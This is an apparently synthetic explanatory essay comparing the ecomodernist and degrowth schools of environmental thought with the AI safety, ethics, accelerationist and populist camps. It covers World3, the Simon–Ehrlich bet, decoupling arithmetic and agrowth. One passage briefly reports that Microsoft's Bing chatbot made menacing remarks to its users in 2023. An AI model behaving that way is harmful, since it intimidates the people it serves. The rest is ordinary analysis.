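# The ecomodernist–degrowth split compared with the camps in AI politics

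## What is being compared, and why?

Ecomodernism and degrowth are rival schools of environmental thought. Ecomodernists believe that technology and economic growth can raise living standards while shrinking human impact on nature. Degrowth advocates want rich countries to plan a fair reduction in production and consumption to stay within ecological limits. Mainstream environmentalism sits between them and is much larger than either.

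AI politics has factions too. Some people chiefly fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, others chiefly object to harm that AI already does, and others want the technology to arrive sooner. Since 2022, several writers have used the environmental movement to explain these divisions or to advise one of the factions. Most of the evidence on both sides of the comparison is American or European, and the party politics is mostly American.

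### The environmental factions

The modern argument over growth dates from 1972. Two years earlier Jay Forrester, a systems professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had offered to build computer models for the Club of Rome, a circle of scientists and economists formed in 1968. Money was short until the Volkswagen Foundation gave $200,000, as Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026) recount in *History of the Club of Rome*. The result was *The Limits to Growth*, in which Meadows and Meadows (1972), with Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, simulated population, industrial output, food, resource depletion and pollution. They warned of environmental and economic collapse within a century if business went on as usual. The book has sold more than ten million copies, and the two schools have been arguing about its thesis ever since. The later dates are these:

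- 1972: In a debate for the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur*, the philosopher André Gorz asks whether capitalism could survive an end to material growth, or even *décroissance* (degrowth). EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, gives this as the word's first use.
- 1979: The philosopher Jacques Grinevald puts the word on a book cover for the first time, as the title for a collection by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who had built a theory on the law of entropy.
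- 2002: After two quiet decades, a conference at Unesco in Paris and a special issue of the Lyon magazine *Silence* turn the word into a movement. Jarrige and Liegey describe this revival as a convergence of anti-development and anti-advertising campaigners.
- 2008: The first international degrowth conference, also in Paris, brings the English word into academic debate, according to degrowth.info's *A History Of Degrowth*.
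- 2015: Eighteen authors, among them Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, the co-founders of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, publish *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*.

*Strategic planning for degrowth*, a paper on spatial planning, defines degrowth as a planned cut in the material resources that flow through an economy, starting with the least necessary production. It differs from a recession because the cut is planned and comes with better care, health and education, first of all for people who lack a decent standard of living. The Paris conference defined degrowth without mentioning economics, as "a voluntary transition toward a just, participatory, and ecologically sustainable society". The movement took root most easily in France, Italy and Spain, and consists largely of local projects and small networks. A French Party for Degrowth has existed since 2006, though according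 to EHNE it used elections only as a platform for debate. Even sympathetic scholars concede that degrowth lacks a broad social coalition. Some critics of growth don't go as far as the full programme and instead favour agrowth, which means being indifferent to whether GDP grows and aiming policy directly at environmental and social goals.

Ecomodernists keep one old environmental ideal, that humanity must shrink its impact on nature, and reject another, that societies must live in harmony with nature. They want people to farm, settle and produce energy more intensively, using less land and leaving the rest to other species. They call their goal decoupling. In relative decoupling, environmental impact grows more slowly than the economy; in absolute decoupling, it falls while the economy grows. The main factual dispute with degrowth is whether absolute decoupling can go far and fast enough.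 The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* places its long-run hopes for energy in advanced nuclear fission, better solar cells and fusion. It also calls for a strong public role, including subsidies and environmental regulation, and objects to equating modernisation with laissez-faire economics. This support for government action matters for the comparison with AI, where the loudest enthusiasts for technology tend to want the state to interfere less.

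Mainstream environmentalism has no founding manifesto, so the label is loose. In the United States it covers organisations such as the Sierra Club and the politicians who work with them. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote a history of the movement's party politics, writes in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that it spent its first decades largely on local fights over smog in Los Angeles, a burning river in Ohio and dams in the Grand Canyon. In the late 1980s it turned to climate change. The official mainstream position on growth is "green growth", the view that GDP can rise without the environmental damage, which *Strengthening the European Semester to Achieve Economies of Wellbeing* attributes to the OECD, the EU and the UN. These institutions are therefore closer to the ecomodernists on economics than many environmental campaigners are, though nuclear power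 has often divided them.

### The AI camps

The AI safety camp is chiefly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the camp to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. (Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that takes money from the camp's largest funder.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice on the list, and around 1998 he declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop.

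Yudkowsky's blog grew into LessWrong, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, where people took human-level AI seriously long before most academics did. Concern about AI also developed separately in effective altruism, a movement that began among Oxford philosophers and tries to do the most good with the available money and evidence. The movement first focused on extreme poverty, but its leading figures came to give more weight to future generations, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Funding for work on AI risk came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but the foundation made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since given the cause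 more than $530 million.

For years the camp worked mostly out of public view, through research posts, think tanks and jobs in government. The founders of the Club of Rome had worked in a similar way, and one early member recalled the aim as "whispering into the ears of those in power". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the camp's campaign larger and more public. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center's statement, and so did the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The camp's demands now range from outside testing and binding rules to a complete halt. Its members disagree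 especially sharply about Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly over safety concerns. Some regard it as the cautious company the field needs, while others see it as another competitor in the race.

The AI ethics camp is mainly concerned with harms AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. It took shape in the mid-2010s among researchers at universities and tech companies. Work published in 2016 on racial bias in face recognition and prison sentencing tools gave it momentum, and Google's firing of the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 became a public cause. Its best-known institutions are the AI Now Institute and FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its influence on American government probably peaked in 2022 with the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In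 2023, when the risk of human extinction from AI was suddenly all over the news, members of the camp asked why speculative dangers were getting more attention than present ones. Justen argues that the camp has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, which adds copyright, energy and water use to the older complaints.

The other reaction to that news came from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few legal restraints. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in late 2022. Its then-anonymous founder, posting as BasedBeffJezos, argued from thermodynamics that intelligence spreads through the universe by capturing ever more energy and may have to leave biology behind. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Accelerationists also make the practical arguments that delay will cause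 deaths that new medicines would have prevented, and that safety rules protect large companies from small competitors and from open-source software.

Fewer people call themselves e/acc than in 2024. As Silicon Valley money moved towards Donald Trump, what observers call the tech right took over much of the accelerationist programme. Its leading figures include Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to the president. Its main legislative aim is preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The populist right emerged as an opposing camp at about the same time. Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and others distrust the big technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious life. The two groups clashed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI.

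The quarrel on the right has continued. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) described conservatives as divided over how to approach AI, and a few weeks later Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, reported the same division at a conservative forum in Texas. That September, alarm about AI brought Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to the same Washington summit (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

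*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the camps differently, into six, including "pragmatists" and a left-wing group called AI Populists. In an earlier edition, Gage explained that the AI Populists start from the question of who has power, and care less about what AI is or will become. Some of them seek a moratorium on data centres to force a larger argument about wealth. Gage also warned in that edition that "safety" means preventing extinction in the safety camp, but preventing bias and discrimination in the ethics camp. Campaign money no longer all supports one side. Super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend without limit, put $72.3 million into the 2026 midterm elections on behalf of AI factions. Gage attributes $27.9 million of that to the tech right, whose Leading the Future network received money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president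 Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. The remaining $44.4 million came from safety and AI Populist groups.

### Who has drawn the comparison

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, asked readers to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way, with people who made AI more powerful and people who feared it being friends and often colleagues. Alexander wanted to explain why safety advocates did not fight the labs the way environmentalists fight oil companies. He reasoned that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most responsive to shame and pass the lead to rivals who cared less. Safety researchers would also lose their access to the newest models and their good name among other AI researchers.

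Heninger replied with a different explanation in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He argued that oil companies and environmentalists want different futures, whereas safety researchers and the people building AI mostly want the same one, a technological utopia that advanced AI would help bring about. He then sorted environmentalists by their attitude to abundant energy, with degrowth at one end, and looked for the group most similar to the safety camp. Of the writers discussed here, he comes closest to using the split between growth and restraint.

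Erik Hoel, a writer with a doctorate in the neuroscience of consciousness, used the comparison for a different purpose, to argue that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists. *I am Bing, and I am evil* appeared in The Intrinsic Perspective in February 2023, just after Microsoft released a chatbot that made menacing remarks to its users. In it, Hoel gave the example of someone in 1970 who was convinced that climate change was dangerous. He argued that this person had no foolproof plan and did not need one, because the right move was activism and the plans could come later. He summed up what works as "panic, lobbying, and outrage", but he ruled out violence.

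In his 2024 historical work, Heninger treats the same movement largely as a warning. AI safety felt to him like environmentalism in the 1960s or climate politics in the 1980s, a young cause on which most of the public was still undecided, and he wanted it to avoid becoming identified with one party. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a shorter and angrier essay, draws a similar lesson from the fact that climate campaigners could appeal to public sympathy for polar bears and their cause still became polarised.

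Practitioners also make the comparison. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who began in environmental policy and concluded from it that campaigners should not trust industry. It also quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who expects an alliance with the wider anti-AI public to go badly because he thinks many of those people misunderstand the problem. The two gave nearly opposite advice about how far to widen the movement, though they were addressing somewhat different questions.

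The comparison has also been made from the climate side. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate professional who spent part of the summer of 2026 reading about AI offered AI safety advocates five lessons. On this account, the climate movement had turned a temperature target into an imaginary cliff edge, treated adaptation as surrender, written China off too early, relied too much on facts and fear, and waited for a crisis to bring about change instead of building a movement to do it.

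Nearly everyone on this list either belongs to the safety camp or is advising it. The ethics camp and the accelerationists appear mainly as others describe them. Most of these writers also treat environmentalism as a single movement with a single record, which is doubtful because environmentalists have disagreed for fifty years about growth, nuclear power and who their allies are.

### Description and prediction

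An analogy of this kind might describe who sides with whom, and why people who share a worry still end up as opponents. It might also predict what happens when a movement picks a certain ally or tactic. Hoel and Heninger both mostly want to predict, because useful advice depends on it.

A description is fairly easy to check, because anyone can look at who funds a group, where its members work and which bills it supports, and then see whether the comparison with environmental politics fits. Even a bad fit can be informative. Alexander's fossil fuel party is funny because oil companies and Greenpeace do not behave like that, and the mismatch makes the reader look for the reason.

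The comparison can help predict what will work in AI politics only if the environmentalists' choice caused the outcome and the same cause would work again. For example, the worst forecasts of global warming have become less severe. Hoel credits collective action and concludes that activism on AI "will work, just as it has before". *Notes from the other existential risk* gives much of the credit to China's build-out of clean energy. Ecomodernists would say that technology is nearly always the main cause of such progress. These explanations overlap, since protest can help to produce the subsidies that make solar panels cheap. But they imply quite different strategies for someone worried about AI, and the improvement in the forecasts is not enough to show which is right.

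The history of partisanship has the same weakness. Heninger's explanation, summarised in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, rests more on the choices of individual decision makers than on deep structural causes, which makes it useful as advice. *A review of why did environmentalism become partisan*, written in the style of a conference referee, argues that his report has critical flaws and should be rejected, but allows that some of the objections might rest on misunderstanding. In AI Impacts' advice to activists, Heninger cautions against learning too much from one case. He also notes that environmentalism is still bipartisan in some countries in Europe and democratic East Asia. Those countries had climate scientists and fossil fuel interests too, so any theory of the American split that is meant to guide AI campaigners ought to explain why environmentalism did not become partisan there.

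## What do ecomodernists and degrowthers disagree about?

Ecomodernists and degrowth advocates disagree about whether a rich economy can keep growing while the damage it does to the environment falls fast enough. They also disagree about how much people in rich countries need, what wild nature is for, and who ought to give something up. Their arguments often mix the forecast about growth with the question of how people should live.

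If engineers learned tomorrow to make steel, beef and jet fuel without harming anything, most ecomodernists would consider the debate over growth settled. Many degrowth advocates would not, because they also want shorter working hours, less advertising and a more equal society. If economists instead proved that emissions cannot fall fast enough in a growing economy, degrowth advocates would feel vindicated, but ecomodernists might still refuse to give up growth. The Breakthrough Institute's manifesto predicts that development will take priority wherever cutting emissions conflicts with billions of people escaping poverty, and adds that climate change should not be those people's most urgent concern. Degrowth advocates don't ask poor countries to shrink their economies either, so the disagreement is mostly about rich countries.

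### What the Limits to Growth model computed

The factual dispute began with World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two loops that drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital produces more to invest in further capital. A maximum area of farmland and a stock of nonrenewable resources, which both industry and farming use, hold growth back. These limits act with a delay, so the simulated economy can grow past the level it can sustain and then fall sharply, which modellers call overshoot and collapse.

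The book presented twelve scenarios running from 1900 to 2100. In the best-known one, the standard run, the world depletes its non-renewable resources. Industrial output then falls, less investment goes into farming, food runs short and the death rate rises. Collapse here meant that later generations would be much worse off, not that humanity would die out.

When the initial resources were doubled, the economy grew for longer but still collapsed, this time because pollution ruined harvests and health. Extra resources add little time when use grows exponentially. A reserve that would last a hundred years at today's rate of use lasts about 47 years if use grows by 3% a year, and a reserve twice as large lasts only about 66. In another scenario, unprecedented technical progress prevented an outright collapse, but the technology cost so much that farming, health and education suffered and living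 standards still declined. Only the "stabilised world" scenario avoided both collapse and decline, because people chose health and schooling over more goods and adopted cleaner technology.

Economists attacked the book's method. William Nordhaus, an uncle of the ecomodernist Ted Nordhaus, called this kind of modelling "measurement without data". Others objected that it gave too little weight to prices, because a scarce metal becomes expensive, which pushes people to find more of it, use less or switch to something else. According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), the model was so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results. The Meadows team always denied that the scenarios were predictions, but the book left readers in little doubt that disaster would follow if people carried on as they were.

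Several researchers have compared the scenarios with events. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run matched best. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Gaya Herrington describes comparing data available in 2019 with four scenarios from a later version of World3. The scenarios with doubled resources and with rapid technical progress fitted best, and the stabilised world fitted worst. Herrington regards the overall fit as a tribute to the model. But the test is weak, because all four scenarios fitted fairly well and, for several variables, they barely diverge until after 2020. Herrington could not distinguish between her two best matches, although one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline.

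Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust parameters from a list of 35 until the model's output matched about fifty years of data as closely as possible. The overall error was 18% lower than in the standard run. The model still collapsed between 2024 and 2030, and resource depletion was again the cause. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The best fit has 102% of the potential workforce at work, and the delay before lasting pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to more than a century. The team also had to use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for all pollution and fossil fuel use as a stand-in for all resources. They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the curves beyond it mean little, because people in a collapsing economy would reorganise it.

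### The bet over five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and therefore expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices back down. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices.

Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more ten years later, after inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less. World population rose from 4.4 billion to 5.3 billion over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

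The size of the cheque puzzles people because the basket's price hardly changed before adjusting for inflation. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) puts it at $1,003.93 in 1990, while prices in general had risen by 57.4%. If the metals had kept up with inflation, the basket would have cost about $1,574. The difference is about $570 in 1990 money, a real fall of 36% and within a few dollars of what Ehrlich paid.

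Simon could easily have lost. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) reran the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, along with 59% of the 25-year periods. These periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices counts many times, and the result depends on which years are included. If the war years are left out and the data extended to 2019, Simon wins about 70% of the time.

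In *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025), Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split between Simon and Ehrlich. She considers the bet a poor test, because both men had theories about the long run and ten years of metal prices are mostly noise. Over the long run she leans towards Simon. The prices of the five metals are not much different from 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

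Even a clear win for Simon on metals would be little evidence about the climate. Mine owners charge for copper, so its price reflects scarcity. Nobody charges for releasing waste into the atmosphere unless a government decides to. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including temperature, carbon dioxide levels and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, comparing it to betting on the condition of the running track when his prediction was about the athletes. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen, but he had a point, since people can live longer and eat better while the planet warms and loses its forests.

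The ecomodernists inherited most of Simon's optimism about materials. The Breakthrough Institute's manifesto says any fixed physical limits to consumption are so theoretical as to be "functionally irrelevant", because with enough energy people can make substitutes for whatever runs short. But it lists climate change, ozone depletion and ocean acidification as serious long-term threats, which Simon's theory of prices does not cover.

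Many critics of growth also worry less now about running out of resources and more often cite planetary boundaries, a 2009 framework that sets limits for nine processes, including climate change and biodiversity loss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which applies post-growth economics to AI, counts seven of the nine limits as already crossed. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in a 2012 report that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. They thought that setting a limit where nature has no threshold expresses a preference about what kind of planet to live on, and that people should weigh such trade-offs region by region. They did not make this objection about the climate, which they accepted has global tipping points. On climate, at least, both schools think total emissions have to fall.

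### The arithmetic of decoupling

How fast it can come down depends on two rates. An economy's environmental impact equals its size multiplied by the impact of each unit of output:

**impact = GDP × impact per unit of GDP**

Economists call the second term intensity. Suppose GDP grows by 2% a year while intensity falls by 1.5%. Each year's emissions are 1.02 × 0.985 = 1.005 times the previous year's, so they still rise by about 0.5% a year, which is called relative decoupling. If intensity falls by 4% a year instead, the multiplier is 1.02 × 0.96 = 0.979. Emissions then fall by about 2% a year, which is called absolute decoupling, and halve in about 33 years.

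Climate targets ask for much more. To cut emissions by 95% in 25 years, a country has to multiply them by the same factor 25 times and end at 0.05. The factor is 0.887, which means a fall of 11.3% every year. Dividing it by the growth factor of GDP gives the fall in intensity that the country needs:

| Change in GDP per year | GDP after 25 years | Fall in intensity needed per year |
|---|---|---|
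| 2% growth | 64% larger | 13.0% |
| No growth | Unchanged | 11.3% |
| 1% shrinkage | 22% smaller | 10.4% |

An ecomodernist will notice that the last column changes little. A country that gives up growth for 25 years ends with an economy 39% smaller than it would otherwise have had, but the required fall in intensity shrinks by less than two percentage points. In every row, nearly all of the reduction has to come from cleaner technology. The Breakthrough Institute's manifesto makes the same point, that even dramatic limits on consumption per person would not achieve much without a profound change in technology.

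Every figure in that column is far beyond what any country has sustained, and a degrowth advocate would argue that rich countries could make the task easier by giving up 2% annual growth. A growing economy also emits more carbon dioxide on the way to the same end point, which adds to warming because warming depends on total emissions over the years.

The equation treats GDP and intensity as if they moved independently, a weakness both sides can exploit. Degrowth advocates would start by cutting things like private jets and oversized cars, and would expand health care and public transport, rather than shrink everything by 1%. That would change what the economy consists of, so intensity would fall along with GDP. Ecomodernists can answer that cleaner steelworks, power stations and grids need investment, which is easier to find in a growing economy, and that a country short of money keeps its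 old boilers and lorries running for longer. Both replies are plausible, but there is no agreed number for either effect to put in the table.

### What countries have achieved so far

The broadest review of the evidence is *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions* (Haberl and colleagues, 2020), which covers 835 peer-reviewed articles. Relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but absolute decoupling over long periods was rare. Some industrial countries had recently achieved it for carbon dioxide, though more weakly when the emissions from making their imports were included. Haberl and colleagues concluded that decoupling at the observed rates could not bring the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require. They recommended strict limits on total resource use and emissions, and measures to reduce demand, alongside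 greater efficiency.

Carbon emissions are easier to decouple from economic growth than raw material use is, and people on both sides tend to cite whichever suits them. A country can replace a coal plant with a wind farm and get the same electricity with far less carbon, but it still needs materials to build houses and railways. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* cites a string of studies to support its conclusion that no economy has yet sustained an absolute decoupling of resource use from GDP. According to *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, growth sceptics argue that a permanent, worldwide decoupling of growth from resource use is impossible. They consider decoupling growth from emissions in line with the Paris Agreement technically possible but highly improbable.

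In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) found eleven high-income countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, whose emissions fell while GDP grew between 2013 and 2019, counting the emissions from producing their imports. At the rates they had achieved, these countries would need on average more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%, and would by then have emitted 27 times their fair share of the carbon that the world can still release while keeping warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that share and keep growing, they would have had to decouple emissions from GDP about ten times faster by 2025.

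A 95% cut spread over 220 years is a fall of about 1.4% a year, compared with 11.3% in the example above. No choice of method is likely to close a gap of that size. But the paper's headline claim, that green growth is not happening, depends on two definitions. The University of Leeds' *Green growth not happening in high-income countries* explains that Vogel and Hickel count growth as green only if emissions fall at a rate consistent with the Paris Agreement. Which rates are consistent depends on how the remaining carbon is divided among countries. They divided it by population, which they consider a minimum standard of fairness because it leaves out past emissions, according to Climate & Capitalism's *Post-growth action needed* (2023). Counting those emissions would give rich countries even less. Someone who rejects equal shares can accept all of Vogel and Hickel's measurements and still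 call Sweden's growth green.

The result is also stronger evidence against growth than for degrowth. If the required rate is ten times the achieved one, stopping growth closes only a small part of the gap. Vogel and Hickel want rich countries to reduce demand as well as speed up technical change, so they can say they never relied on a smaller GDP alone. An ecomodernist can reply that Vogel and Hickel have shown that no route can reach the 1.5°C target.

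Some studies find more countries cutting emissions while growing, but they use weaker criteria. The Breakthrough Institute found 32 countries whose economies grew while their emissions, including those from imports, fell over the 14 years to 2019. The cuts ranged from 1% in Norway to 52% in Ireland. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* fitted a curve to each country's emissions and GDP per person, and found that the two had recently moved in opposite directions in 49 of 164 countries. Those 49 produced 42% of the GDP in the sample, but they include North Korea and Burundi, which are not usually considered examples of green growth. These two probably qualified because emissions and GDP also move in opposite directions when income falls and emissions rise.

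More recent figures haven't changed the argument much. The Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* counted 35 countries in which fossil emissions had fallen significantly over the past decade while the economy grew, roughly twice as many as in the decade before. It also projected that the world's fossil emissions would rise by 1.1% in 2025, to a record high. Absolute decoupling is clearly no longer rare, but it is still much too slow.

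Ecomodernists can accept all of this. "An Ecomodernist Manifesto" conceded in 2015 that nations were not cutting the carbon intensity of their economies fast enough to stay reliably below 2°C, and it called for governments to speed this up. The remaining factual disagreement is about how far past rates limit future ones, which historical data can't settle. Degrowth advocates see decades of slow progress and doubt that it will suddenly become ten times faster. Ecomodernists think that most countries have never seriously tried, and that clean technology spreads faster once it is cheap.

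### The case for sparing land

The Breakthrough Institute's manifesto is most distinctive in its argument about land. People already use roughly half of all ice-free land, mostly for grazing, farming and forestry, and the manifesto counts on higher yields to free some of it, under the slogan "Nature unused is nature spared." It reports that the land needed to feed the average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s, and that forest now covers about 80% of New England, up from about 50% at the end of the nineteenth century. It also disputes the common view that simple living is easier on nature, arguing that one or two million people hunted most of North America's large mammals to extinction and that as much as three-quarters of all deforestation took place before the Industrial Revolution. It concludes that dense cities, high-yield farms and nuclear power are good for wildlife,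 and that low-yield farming and suburbs are bad for it.

Critics reply that higher yields do not reliably spare land. Better harvests can make farming more profitable and so encourage farmers to clear more forest. Between 1970 and 2005, rising yields for ten major crops seldom coincided with a shrinking cultivated area. The two coincided more often in countries that had programmes to take land out of cultivation and were importing more grain, which moves some of the farming elsewhere. The cause of the higher yields also matters. When technology lets farmers grow more with the same inputs, land use worldwide tends to fall, whereas a switch to more valuable crops often leads to deforestation. The ecomodernists' best reply is that they never expected higher yields alone to spare land. The manifesto says that wild nature will still need conservation politics and a wilderness movement to demand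 it.

That reply depends more on values than on yields. The manifesto admits that people could prosper materially on a planet with much less wildlife, and that its case for sparing nature is mainly spiritual and aesthetic. Many degrowth advocates object to the idea of wild nature as a place that people visit but otherwise leave alone. They regard small farmers and indigenous communities as nature's defenders, and they find it condescending that the manifesto describes farm work as a burden people need to be freed from. Some ecomodernists have since moved closer to this view and argue that conservation works best when local communities run it.

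### The case against growth as a goal

Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the degrowth side in *Post-growth*. Post-growth is an umbrella term for views, including degrowth, that reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They review concerns that further growth in these countries may not be environmentally sustainable, may no longer do people much good, and may not be achievable because growth rates have been falling. They want governments to aim directly at human wellbeing within planetary boundaries.

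Degrowth is difficult because modern states depend on growth. When an economy stops growing by accident, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and pension funds run short. Kallis and colleagues call these problems growth dependencies and treat them as things to redesign. They review economic models in which a country manages without growth, for example by shortening working hours to share out the available work. They also review research on how societies could meet basic needs with less energy and material. They acknowledge that important questions remain open, above all how a country would get through the transition politically.

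Degrowthers' claim that more income does little for people whose needs are already met is both the most attractive part of their case and one of the most disputed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that for most Americans happiness keeps rising with income well past the level of comfort. The study compares richer and poorer people at a given time, so it does not show that a whole country becomes happier as it grows. Richer people may be happier because they are better off than their neighbours, an advantage that growth cannot give everyone.

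In Works in Progress' *Ted Nordhaus on ecomodernism* (2021), Nordhaus argues that birth rates fell because economic growth moved families from farms to cities, where children were no longer farm labour and parents invested more in each of them. He says degrowth advocates "will never recognize" this. That is a strong argument for growth in poor countries, but the degrowth programme is aimed at rich countries, which went through that change long ago. His political argument, that voters and governments have consistently refused to give up growth now to avoid losses later, is harder to rebut. He regards economists' calls for them to do so as mere discourse. He also dismisses the idea of natural limits that societies must stay within as "just nonsense", which goes further than the manifesto's language about climate risk.

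Degrowth research has a quality problem as well. In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh (2024) classed almost 90% of 561 studies as opinion rather than analysis. Few studies used data or formal models, and many of those that did relied on small or unusual samples. Most gave policy advice without evaluating the policies. Of the few that examined public support, a majority judged degrowth politically infeasible. Van den Bergh is a long-standing critic of degrowth with a rival theory, and a new field that questions basic goals will produce a lot of conceptual writing. Even so, degrowthers are asking rich countries to attempt something unprecedented, and they need better evidence that it would work.

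### Agrowth

Van den Bergh's rival theory is agrowth. Because he considers GDP a poor measure of progress, he would have governments put a price on environmental damage, through a carbon tax or a fixed number of tradable permits, and accept whatever happens to GDP. Under a strict limit on emissions, the economy will keep growing if the optimists are right about technology and slow down if they are wrong. Emissions will fall either way, so a government could act without first settling the forecast.

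King, Savin and Drews surveyed 789 climate policy researchers around the world for *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* (2023), and 73% held views closer to agrowth or degrowth than to green growth. Agrowth was the most popular of the three. The survey measures specialists' opinions, not whether economies can decouple, and the people most willing to answer questions about growth may not be typical of their field. It does show that green growth has less support among climate policy researchers than government documents would suggest.

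Both of the older schools object to agrowth. Degrowth advocates argue that a government cannot be indifferent to growth while jobs, pensions and public debt depend on it, so those dependencies have to be removed first. On the ecomodernist side, Nordhaus doubts that taxes and regulation can take the world to zero carbon. He argues in Works in Progress that the necessary technologies were missing and that public money had to create them. A carbon price high enough to settle the argument between the two schools would also have to survive elections in countries where it made petrol and heating more expensive. If growth slowed, voters there would decide whether that was acceptable.

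## Which AI camp resembles which environmental faction?

Writers have matched the AI camps to the environmental factions in at least five ways, and the results conflict. Different writers liken people who fear an AI catastrophe to degrowthers, to ecomodernists, or to engineers who make oil pipelines safer. Most of these comparisons start from one attitude that two groups share and then treat the groups as alike in everything else. A fairer test would compare the groups' views on economic growth, the technology in question, markets and regulation.

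Ecomodernists favour growth and new technology, but want the state to fund much of that technology and set its direction. Degrowth advocates accept some technologies and reject others, distrust markets, and favour fixed caps on resource use.

### Safety advocates as degrowthers

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) offers the simplest matching. It describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names the campaign has used, starting with "existential risk". The list also includes "tech ethics", "de-growth", "the limits of growth" and the precautionary principle, a family of rules for preventing serious harms before anyone is certain of them. This puts the AI safety camp, the AI ethics camp and the degrowth movement on the same side. Andreessen also writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and calls the preventable ones "a form of murder".

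Andreessen is wrong about the safety camp's view of growth. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Degrowth advocates, by contrast, don't want the rich world's GDP to double again at all. Andreessen is closer to right about regulation, because many safety advocates and most degrowth advocates would let a government limit an activity before anyone has proved that it causes disaster.

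Andreessen's own programme shares some ideas with ecomodernism, but not its aim of having people take up less of the planet. He calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and holds that inventive societies look after nature better than stagnant ones. His list of patron saints includes Julian Simon, who won the bet over metal prices, and Stewart Brand, who co-wrote *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*. However, he wants a population of 50 billion or more, and he would raise everyone to the rich world's level of energy use and then multiply that by a thousand.

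The average American uses energy at a rate of roughly 9 kilowatts. If eight billion people each used a thousand times as much, they would release about 72,000 terawatts of heat, more than half of what the Earth absorbs from the sun. Energy from clean power stations also ends up as heat, so even unlimited fusion power would not make the plan compatible with leaving room for nature unless people used most of the energy in space.

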